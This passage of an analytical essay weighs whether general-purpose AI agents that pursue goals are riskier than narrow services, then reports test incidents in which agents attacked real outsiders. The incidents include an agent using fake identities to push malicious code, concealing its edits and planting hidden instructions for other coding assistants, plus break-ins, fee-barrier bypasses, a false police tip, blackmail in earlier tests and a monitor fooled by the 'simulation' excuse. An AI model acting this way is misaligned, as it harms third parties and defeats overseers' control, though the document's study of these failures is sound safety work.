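A similar caution applies to arguments about power. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that very intelligent agents will actually seek it. Likewise, the billing agent may never take a harmful route, even if one is available and useful to it.

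The extra sequences matter little unless a model can also combine its skills. The merged models in Wang and colleagues' tests were often poor at this, but commercial agents have since improved, at least in some uses. In his newsletter *Import AI 441* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes asking Claude for several years to build a search system for his archive of past issues, with each earlier attempt meeting some obstacle. In January 2026 an agent version mapped and copied his website, installed the software, converted the articles into a searchable form and built an interface, all in under an hour. Clark remarks that it chained together things that Claude could do only as separate skills the year before, though this is one satisfied user's account.

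Access gives a system more ways to pursue a goal, and does so more directly than knowledge does. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the actions open to a system its affordances. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be highly intelligent and still have none. An AI system confined to an isolated computer has a few, because it can influence the people who operate it. Internet access provides many more. Bengio and colleagues note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so restricting a system to online actions is a weaker limit than it sounds.

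### Whether breadth also prevents harm

Broad knowledge can also make a model less likely to pursue its goal by harmful means. A narrow program trained only to make tests pass would have no information about whether a key belongs to another team or whether using it without permission is misconduct. A general model has been trained on employment contracts, security policies and many stories about people who got into trouble for similar misconduct.

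In 2019, Drexler suggested that AI systems could learn from news, fiction, law and philosophy to predict what people would approve of. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. An agent could then check a plan against these predictions and ask a person when it expected the plan to cause concern. Drexler warned that the predictions might work fairly well for driving but very badly for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

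Breadth of knowledge may therefore lower q, while breadth of skill and access raises H. If the first effect were large enough, a broad agent would be safer than a narrow agent with the same tools. Similarly, someone choosing which of two people to leave alone with a company's server would probably prefer the one who understood the company.

But knowing that people would object to an action only helps if training makes the model act on that knowledge. A reward based only on the test result does not distinguish a model that respects the rule from one that knowingly breaks it. The same knowledge could also help a model predict which violations nobody will notice. So the argument about routes is not enough by itself to establish that breadth makes an agent worse. That depends on what developers reward and how the trained models behave.

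### Why added routes are hard to foresee

Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can list in advance every harmful route a general agent might take, which a developer would need to do to penalise or block each one. They compare the problem to writing laws, where people with a strong interest in finding loopholes can often obey the letter of a law while breaking its spirit. A more capable system can search more thoroughly for loopholes, so a small ambiguity in its instructions may matter a great deal.

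Narrow agents exploit gaps too, but their developers have fewer kinds of misconduct to check for. A code-repair service can alter the program, alter the test or return nothing useful, and a reviewer can learn to recognise the bad patches. A general-purpose agent could also misuse company money, other teams' credentials or its ability to message strangers, which a software-testing specialist would not ordinarily think to check.

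Drexler's 2019 warning about a money-maximising system has the same structure. If the system crashed a power grid to profit from a fall in share prices, it would be pursuing a financial goal but harming the electricity supply. An expert in trading risks might not have tested for this, and an engineer at the power company would have no reason to examine a trading program.

Drexler also gave this imagined system access to other AI services. It would not need the skills to attack a power grid if it could find a service that had them. So a component with narrow skills can become part of a broad system, though putting all the skills in one set of weights is the most direct route to breadth. Drexler added that developers can merge the separate levels at which he hoped to exercise control, and that having means of control does not by itself prevent accidents or abuse.

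### Whether boundaries between components expose a crossing

In a system of specialized services, a plan that moves from one field to another has to pass between components. To get a working key, the code-repair service would have to request one explicitly from another service, which could refuse or check whether the repair job was authorized to use company credentials.

The toy count illustrates how many such requests there would be. Of the 60 crossing sequences, 24 change field once and 36 change field twice. Those sequences would produce 24 + 72 = 96 messages between components if each field had its own component, and none if one model handled all four fields.

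The premise about boundaries is still too strong. The scaffolding around a single model records every command it runs, every page it opens and every email it sends. A reviewer of this record will find the command that copied the key. Agents usually also write out some of their reasoning, which may explain why the model copied it.

Merging the components also removes the request that would come before the action and the second party that could refuse that request. The decision to look for someone else's key happens inside the model, and its first outward sign may be the command that copies the key. Unless the software holds that command for approval, a reviewer can discover the problem only after the command has run.

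Separate components can also make a harmful plan harder to detect. One service might look up who manages a supplier's accounts, another might draft a friendly email, and a third might send it. Each job looks harmless on its own. A single agent leaves one record of the whole plan in order, which can be easier to judge than fragments in three places. Boundaries between services improve detection only if a person or another program examines what crosses them and has enough information about the purpose to object.

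The premise holds only in a narrower form. Combining the skills in one model removes natural points at which another component could refuse to continue and stop a plan early, but the plan can still be observed.

### Whether removing one property is enough

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers of escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most such dangers. Breadth as used here falls under two of these pillars, since broad knowledge and skill are part of intelligence and broad access is part of affordances.

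The proposed Scientist AI removes goal-directedness, so it would have no preference about what happens in the world. It would produce theories that explain what people have observed and estimate the probability of answers to questions. The design also limits affordances, since the system's only action is to give probabilities. Its designers restrict both goal-directedness and affordances, although they think restricting one would be enough, because each is a matter of degree and a single restriction may turn out to be incomplete.

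Narrow agents pursue goals but lack breadth. A developer can train such an agent on limited data for one task, or distill it from a general model, and then restrict its actions to its own field, such as driving a car or operating a robot for drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents might be safe to use if their abilities are limited enough, though they say the risks never disappear entirely and warn that several such agents could collude.

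This supports the view that the combination matters, but the support comes mostly from reasoning about what the dangers require. To resist shutdown, for example, a system needs both a goal that gives it a reason to resist and a means of acting on it. The argument does not establish how far a developer must reduce a pillar before the danger becomes small. It also does not cover every serious harm, such as those a self-driving car can cause.

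Removing goal pursuit from a broad system is easy to reverse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask a system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and report what happened. This is the ordinary scaffolding loop, and a few lines of software can run it, so a broad chatbot can easily be turned into a broad agent. That agent would probably be less persistent than a model trained on long tasks, but it would no longer rely on a person to decide whether to take each action. A translation model would be much less useful in such a loop.

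In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy until people can guarantee that they are secure. He thinks this combination makes humans so effective and would allow machines to replace them completely. According to the essay's executive summary, AI systems at the time might be very capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope.

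Aguirre therefore proposes that developers of systems with all three properties face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not careless. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability. The rule would give companies a financial reason to leave out at least one property of their choice.

He favours what he calls Tool AI, which can be very powerful as long as it does not combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He also allows people to combine such tools into sophisticated systems under human oversight. That oversight is essential because several narrow tools and a general chatbot running together without any person involved could have all three properties as a system, even though no single component did. A rule that applied only to individual components would not cover such a system.

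Aguirre is mainly concerned with systems that match or exceed the best human ability, and his conclusions are about the loss of human control over civilisation. The copied key is a far smaller matter, but it can still serve as a test of his claim because the same three properties make it possible.

### Soares's objection

Soares thinks that dividing AI into services does not avoid the problem of making AI safe. In July 2022 he wrote imaginary dialogues with other researchers, acknowledging that he might be misrepresenting them. In one, he replies to an "Imaginary Eric", who stands for Drexler, that either the separate services miss what is essential to intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole safety problem.

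The first half concerns whether narrow services could do enough to protect the world from more dangerous AI that someone else might build. Specialised systems translate, drive cars and help to discover drugs, but a good translation system does not provide that protection. Soares expected undivided systems to improve rapidly and cause a catastrophe before people working with separate services could prevent it.

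The second half is more important here because it contradicts the idea that separating services is what matters. If a service for planning research has to understand people, computers and institutions to plan well, it is already broad. If it also searches hard for plans that work, it has both breadth and goal pursuit. Leaving translation and coding to separate systems does little to change that.

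However, Drexler meant his 2019 case against collusion to hold even for superintelligent components that nobody trusts. On this point, he and Soares disagree more about whether an arrangement of other components can contain the intelligence than about where it will be.

Soares's argument is weakest for intermediate cases. Soares treats a component as either too limited to matter or general enough to contain the entire problem, but the four kinds of system differ by degree. An agent that can repair code and read documentation, but has no email account and cannot see other teams' files, is useful and has fewer ways to do harm. Soares could answer that this stops being true once a component is capable enough to get around its restrictions on its own. The billing example cannot settle that, because its agent has fairly ordinary ability.

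### Drexler's replies

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but by 2023 he accepted that one general technology, the language model, could provide many of them. He also thought general agentic systems might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. But he knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable combination of task-focused ones.

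He also considered it less dangerous to add task-specific training to a model that had learned about the world from text than to produce general knowledge and skills through extensive reinforcement learning in many environments. This is less reassuring about current models than it was about those of early 2023, because developers now add extensive reinforcement learning in many fields to models that already have broad knowledge.

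In Drexler's open agency model, a system consists of separate roles, and people make the main decisions. In his essay on the model, he still counted dangerous agents among the threats, whether they were autonomous or under human direction. He wanted the other systems, taken together, to make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organise "task-focused behavior rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". He models such systems on human institutions: several AI systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets, and others monitor the results. He agrees that systems with unbounded goals would tend to seek resources and evade constraints, but he regards building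 them as a design choice.

His contrast between task-focused behaviour and autonomous goal pursuit leaves out agents that do both, such as the billing agent. Its task is bounded and could be finished in ten minutes, but it also pursues its goal, in the sense that it looks for ways around obstacles. An agent with a bounded task but no limits on the means it may use can do harm without ever adopting an open-ended goal.

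His evidence that multi-component systems dominate is a February 2024 statement by the Berkeley AI Research group. Many products still combine several models and tools. But he also describes people copying diverse models across machines and using them in thousands of roles, and copying does not create diversity.

Drexler's 2019 warning and his 2026 reply are consistent. A system that pursues rewards with open access to the internet is dangerous, and a workflow with narrow authority, competing proposals and human decisions is much less so. In both, safety depends on the choices people make about tasks, access and structure, but he says little in either about what people will choose. In some circumstances people would want agents even if powerful non-agentic systems were available, as when an employee wants a test fixed before lunch. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide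 to his work, lists these circumstances among its missing topics.

### What each property does to the four protections

Breadth and goal pursuit weaken Drexler's four protections in different ways. A task can stay bounded even when the system is broad, as Drexler's example of a translator shows. Goal pursuit makes the task harder to keep bounded, because an agent may find an instrumental subgoal useful even before its deadline. A narrow agent can pursue such subgoals only within its field, while a broad agent can pursue them through credentials, money and other people.

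A broadly skilled system by definition has skills that a given task doesn't require, whether or not it pursues goals. Goal pursuit makes the system more likely to use those skills without being asked.

Limits on information and access can fail simply because a model has broad knowledge, if that knowledge includes what its developers meant to withhold. A narrow agent pursuing a goal can also test these limits by trying every way around them, although it may have few ways to try. An agent that has broad knowledge and pursues goals can look for a gap and is more likely to know how to use it.

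Replacing several specialists with one general model removes some of the benefit of diverse components, because the model may make the same errors in every role. Goal pursuit alone reduces that benefit much less, since narrow agents with opposed tasks can still check one another, unless they learn to satisfy their checkers instead of doing the work.

Breadth alone therefore weakens three of the four protections, and goal pursuit alone weakens one and strains another, so each protection can start to weaken without both properties being present. The argument that the combination is especially dangerous is that it makes these failures worse, particularly for bounded tasks and limited access.

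| Protection | Breadth alone | Goal pursuit alone | Both in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks | Little effect | Weakened: subgoals can arise before the deadline | Weakened further: subgoals can extend into other fields |
| Absent off-task skills | Removed, if the breadth is in skills | Little effect | Removed, and the model may use the skills unasked |
| Limited information and access | Weakened: the model may already know what others withhold | Strained: the agent tries ways around limits but has few | Weakened most: the agent looks for gaps and can use them |
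| Diverse components that check one another | Weakened: one model may repeat its errors in every role | Little effect, unless agents learn to satisfy their checkers | Weakened further: no other component receives a request that it could refuse |

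## What general-purpose agents have done in tests and in use

In July 2026, a real agent went much further than the imaginary billing agent that copied another team's key. It was working on a difficult task in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models. Anthropic disclosed several related cases that summer and autumn. How much such cases count against general-purpose agents depends on whether the conduct went outside the task's field, whether it came from pursuing a goal, and whether a narrower system would have behaved differently on the same task.

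### The attack on a software maintainer

UK AISI tested the hacking ability of seven models by asking agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of the 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to its own Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35 attempts, accounted for the tenth. The other five models did not act against real people or organisations in any of their 44 attempts.

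In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

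For these tests, AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent acted the same way despite having the instructions it needed.

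UK AISI attributes the conduct mainly to persistence. Nobody asked the agent to deceive anyone, but the task was hard and the agent kept looking for ways to complete it. This closely fits the argument about routes. The open internet and the model's skill at writing code and persuasive messages gave it many harmful routes, and it was likely to take one because the intended route seemed closed. The chance of catching it in time was low because nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed it on July 28, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network.

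The agent clearly exceeded its authority, because the maintainer had nothing to do with the simulated network. It is harder to say whether the agent also left the field of its task, since human hackers also deceive people and tamper with software that their targets use. A specialist model trained only on hacking might have learned to do the same. Confining a system to one field therefore does very little to protect outsiders when attacking them is an ordinary method in that field.

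An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. Drexler had hoped that diverse components would check one another, and had proposed preventing collusion by giving systems no memory of earlier problems. These agents ran independently, but a public website served as a common memory.

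AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted. AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

### Whether the model was simply mistaken

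During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the incident was mostly a failure of test design. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the incident with better information:

1. In long runs, software periodically replaces an agent's full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code.
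2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system imitated the responses of the internet, so nothing reached real people.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

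With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Information that the target was a real person made no visible difference to how often it attacked.

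Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

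Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave in the replays for treating the maintainer as simulated. A common one was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All the invalid arguments favoured carrying on with the attack, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They think the motive was probably to complete the task, but acknowledge that this is hard to establish.

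The replays are the best available evidence on the claim that broad knowledge restrains an agent. Mythos 5 knew enough to recognise the harm, since it could do so when asked. But while working on the task, it used what it had learned about hacking exercises mostly to make excuses. The model had the same weights, and so the same breadth of knowledge, whether it was pursuing the goal or answering a question about it.

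The difference could have a more specific cause, such as safety training that focuses on direct questions and carries over poorly to long tasks. The AISI researchers raised this possibility but had too little information about Anthropic's training to test it. Even if this explanation is right, goal pursuit would still matter, because the failure would still occur when the model acts on long tasks.

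### A hundred other scenarios

A replay of one incident can't show how common such conduct is. The same researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an authorised target and a history of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an unrelated project.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
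|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
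| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why they stopped, but it is still important for interpreting the rest of the table. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same inclinations would probably attack more often. Rates rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its working record in 153 of 200 runs.

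The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on a real network. But even in the simulation, the attacks went beyond its instructions.

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are both broad models trained to complete long tasks, but Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in one run out of 300. If that gap holds elsewhere, breadth and goal pursuit make such attacks possible without making them likely, and their frequency depends heavily on the details of training. However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognizing the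 test.

After testing Mythos 5 before release, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the 100 scenarios, however, Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

The AISI incident caused no confirmed harm to outsiders. Four other incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026, did affect outside systems. All four happened during hacking exercises provided by one outside supplier. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As in AISI's test, the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

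The four models behaved differently once they were online:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of the same name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it recognised that the systems were real.
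- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the three cases it had then found as closer to operational failures, saying Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the preceding run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

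The second experiment separates goal pursuit from knowledge even more clearly than AISI's questions do. The copies had the same weights and were given the same evidence. They differed only in not having made a long attempt to solve the exercise, and they interpreted the evidence better.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better information about authorisation could have prevented much of the harm it did, whereas stopping Mythos 5 would probably have required an order or a technical barrier.

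Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the assigned exercise. Unlike the agents in AISI's test, the models did not conceal what they had done or work with other agents. The incidents are strong evidence of persistence, as defined earlier, but no evidence of a lasting goal. Mythos 5 entered a security company's database, and the effect on the company was much the same whether or not the model had such a goal.

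Incidents this serious appear to be rare. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs, and found only the same four. But the great majority of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents had few chances to harm outsiders. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review. Even dividing by that smaller number doesn't give the incident rate for agents with a hard task, an open internet connection and no safeguards, the combination that led to the four incidents.

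The company also found that its new live monitors reliably caught these behaviours, and that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, the version for general sale, would have blocked the three main incidents. However, another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because, like the model, it accepted the argument that everything was simulated. A second component can therefore fail as a check without colluding, by accepting the first one's account of the facts.

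### False tips and fee barriers

Hacking tests involve attacking something, so misconduct in them may not carry over to other work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more ordinary cases, some on the websites of US government agencies. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents, with minimal real-world effects. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

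Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved killing and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not mention forms in general.

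The police system marked the tip, dated July 18, as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

The cause of this mistake was broad access combined with an assignment that had almost no limits. Goal pursuit had little to do with it, since Haiku 4.5 met no obstacle to work around. It came up with a plausible task for the page and carried it out. It also stayed within its field, because the assignment covered any page on the web. A simple program that filled in random forms with generated text could have made the same mistake. The remedy is a tighter assignment or less access.

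The cases of fee barriers and link shorteners are closer to the billing example. In each, a model got around a restriction that blocked its result. The harm was slight, but this is the behavior to expect from agentic reinforcement learning if its checks score only the result.

There is less evidence from ordinary customer use. In August, UK AISI saw no clear indication of activity like the July attack outside testing, and Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI reported signs that a model suspected it was in a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal deployment traffic. This suggests some caution, because some models working on real jobs already entertain the idea that Mythos 5 used as an excuse.

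### Whether training for agent work is to blame

The incidents show what finished models did, but not which part of their training was responsible. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* by fine-tuning safety-trained models on demonstrations of harmless agent tasks, either browsing websites or writing code. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on both ordinary and harmful tasks in the same field. The table gives the before and after percentages for five of the eight cases.

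| Model and field | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 to 22.4 | 23.8 to 61.9 | 31.8 to 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 to 17.0 | 27.0 to 54.0 | 3.2 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 to 7.3 | 14.3 to 57.1 | 3.2 to 12.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 to 70.2 | 30.1 to 42.0 | 40.1 to 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 to 83.9 | 50.2 to 77.8 | 19.9 to 3.2 |

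Every model completed more harmful tasks after training on harmless ones, partly because the models had become more competent. On the web tasks, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often than before but completed far more of the harmful tasks, many of which they had presumably failed at earlier. Llama and Gemini more clearly lost restraint, since their refusals fell steeply.

The models could still refuse. When the researchers made Llama's replies begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, although its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. A method that searched automatically for better opening words raised refusals by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on coding, and lowered ordinary performance by only 1.8%. As with Mythos 5, the model could still behave more safely but did not do so when it started work on a task.

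This experiment is less relevant to goal pursuit than its title implies. The models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The user supplied the harmful goals, so the experiment measured obedience, and the models did not have to find a harmful route by themselves. The harmful tasks were also in the same field as the models' training.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (July 2026) compares models fine-tuned on different sets of agent data, including ordinary examples of tool use. After fine-tuning, all of the models did worse on general safety tests, by similar amounts, but no worse on a standard test of knowledge. Their misconduct as agents differed clearly between training sets, which a developer who looked only at the general tests would have missed. Removing the harmful actions from a training set that contained them did not remove the resulting misconduct, which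 must therefore have come from something less visible in the examples.

Fine-tuning a model for a single purpose can also make it misbehave far outside that purpose. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes this in models trained to write insecure code.

The two investigations of Mythos 5 reached different views on whether reinforcement learning encouraged its biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. A model that reasons away its doubts completes more tasks, so rewarding completion would reinforce the habit. They had no access to the training, so this is a hypothesis. Anthropic, which did have access, found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but these did not become more common during training. The company took this as a sign that its training tasks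 do not directly encourage the habit, and it found no single root cause.

Anthropic's finding is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning steadily produces more self-deception. Reinforcement learning could still play a smaller role if its rewards did nothing to discourage a habit that was already present at the start.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

If bad habits can carry over from one task to another in a broad model, good habits might too, and the newer Claude models provide some evidence of this. Anthropic built a version of the hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. In that version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

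The 30% rate is much higher than the 1% or less that the same two models had in AISI's 100 scenarios. The tests differ in several ways, and a task with no permitted solution puts far more pressure on an agent than one that is merely difficult. In every harmful case, the newer models had also first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Neither figure is a good estimate of what they would do on a customer's server, but the difference between models is in the same direction in both tests.

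Anthropic found that adding more alignment training tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation it had kept out of training. A broad model needs this kind of transfer because nobody can train it separately against every way it could cause harm.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct in one set of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits. Learning to reason about other people's choices evidently taught the models something more general than training on the test-like cases did.

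Earlier tests placed models in invented situations where they could protect themselves or their goals, for example by blackmail, and several did. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's explanation that the models picked up the behaviour from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic considers the behaviour gone from newer models. On this account, broad knowledge caused the problem, since a model trained only on code would have read no such stories. Broad knowledge may also help fix it, because a model needs some understanding of ethics before anyone can train it to give ethical advice.

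Other tests have found new kinds of misconduct. Anthropic describes simulations in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no case of it. Misconduct therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, so finding none in one kind of work is weak evidence that there will be none in another.

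Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Mythos 5 fits that description. Its training enabled it to judge the attack correctly when asked about it, but did not stop it from carrying the attack out. Training can generalize, as it did in *Teaching Claude Why*, but developers can't yet count on this, and their tests before release did not reveal where it had failed to generalize.

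### Comparisons with narrower systems

Investigators did not test a narrower system on the same task in any of the incidents, replays or simulated scenarios. Every model in AISI's investigation was general-purpose. The agents in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues were fine-tuned on only one kind of work, but each was still built on a general model.

The investigators compared a model at work with the same model answering questions. They also varied what the model knew, what it was forbidden to do, and which model they used. The first comparison is fairly good evidence that pursuing a goal makes a model behave worse when breadth stays the same. No corresponding experiment held goal pursuit fixed and reduced breadth, so the evidence supports only half of the claim that goal pursuit and breadth are more dangerous together than apart.

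A fair comparison between general and specialized agents would be difficult to arrange. Suppose researchers trained an agent only on network intrusion, rewarded it as Mythos 5 was rewarded, and gave it the same tools and open connection. If it never deceived a maintainer, it might have lacked the skill to do so, which is the protection Drexler had in mind. But it might also have been too weak to do the assigned task, and then its low rate of misconduct would mean little. GPT-5.5's rate of zero in the 100 scenarios is already hard to interpret for this reason. The researchers would need a specialist that matched the general model at the permitted part of the task, and would then have to count how often each misbehaved when the permitted route was closed.

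They would also need tasks other than hacking. A hacking specialist's skills include attacking third parties, so a hacking exercise is biased towards finding that narrowness does not help. The billing repair would be a fairer test, because specialist coding work does not call for opening accounts or writing to strangers. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many of the nine Mythos 5 runs a capable but narrow agent would have avoided.

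## Whether a narrow service made from a general model is really narrow

Like Hahm and colleagues, most companies that sell specialised services now start from a general model. They fine-tune it on examples from one trade, or write instructions that keep it to one subject, and sell the result as a parcel chatbot or a legal assistant. Drexler expected a service's lack of skills outside its task to provide protection. Whether these services have that protection depends on how much of the general model's other abilities remain.

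### Three senses of a narrow model

A model can be narrow in three senses:

- **It lacks other skills.** Nothing in its weights would enable it to write software, whatever anyone asks.
- **It has other skills but does not show them.** The parcel chatbot declines to write software because its instructions or fine-tuning discourage it.
- **It has other skills but cannot act on them.** The chatbot could write a program, but the system around it provides no way to run one.

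Hiding a model's off-task skills does not give the same protection as their absence, because a hidden skill can reappear when a user finds the right wording, when a customer fine-tunes the model again, or when an agent meets an obstacle that the skill would remove. Preventing a model from acting on the skills it has is a separate protection, which depends on the access it is given.

Retraining can distinguish a missing skill from a hidden one, which ordinary tests cannot do because the model fails them in both cases. Suppose a model needs n training examples to reach a certain standard, and a similar model that never had the skill needs n₀. If n/n₀ is close to 1, the skill was missing, and if it is close to zero, the skill was hidden.

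By this test, fine-tuning mostly hides skills. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place. It also notes that existing methods for making a finished model resist retraining consistently fail within a few hundred further training steps.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

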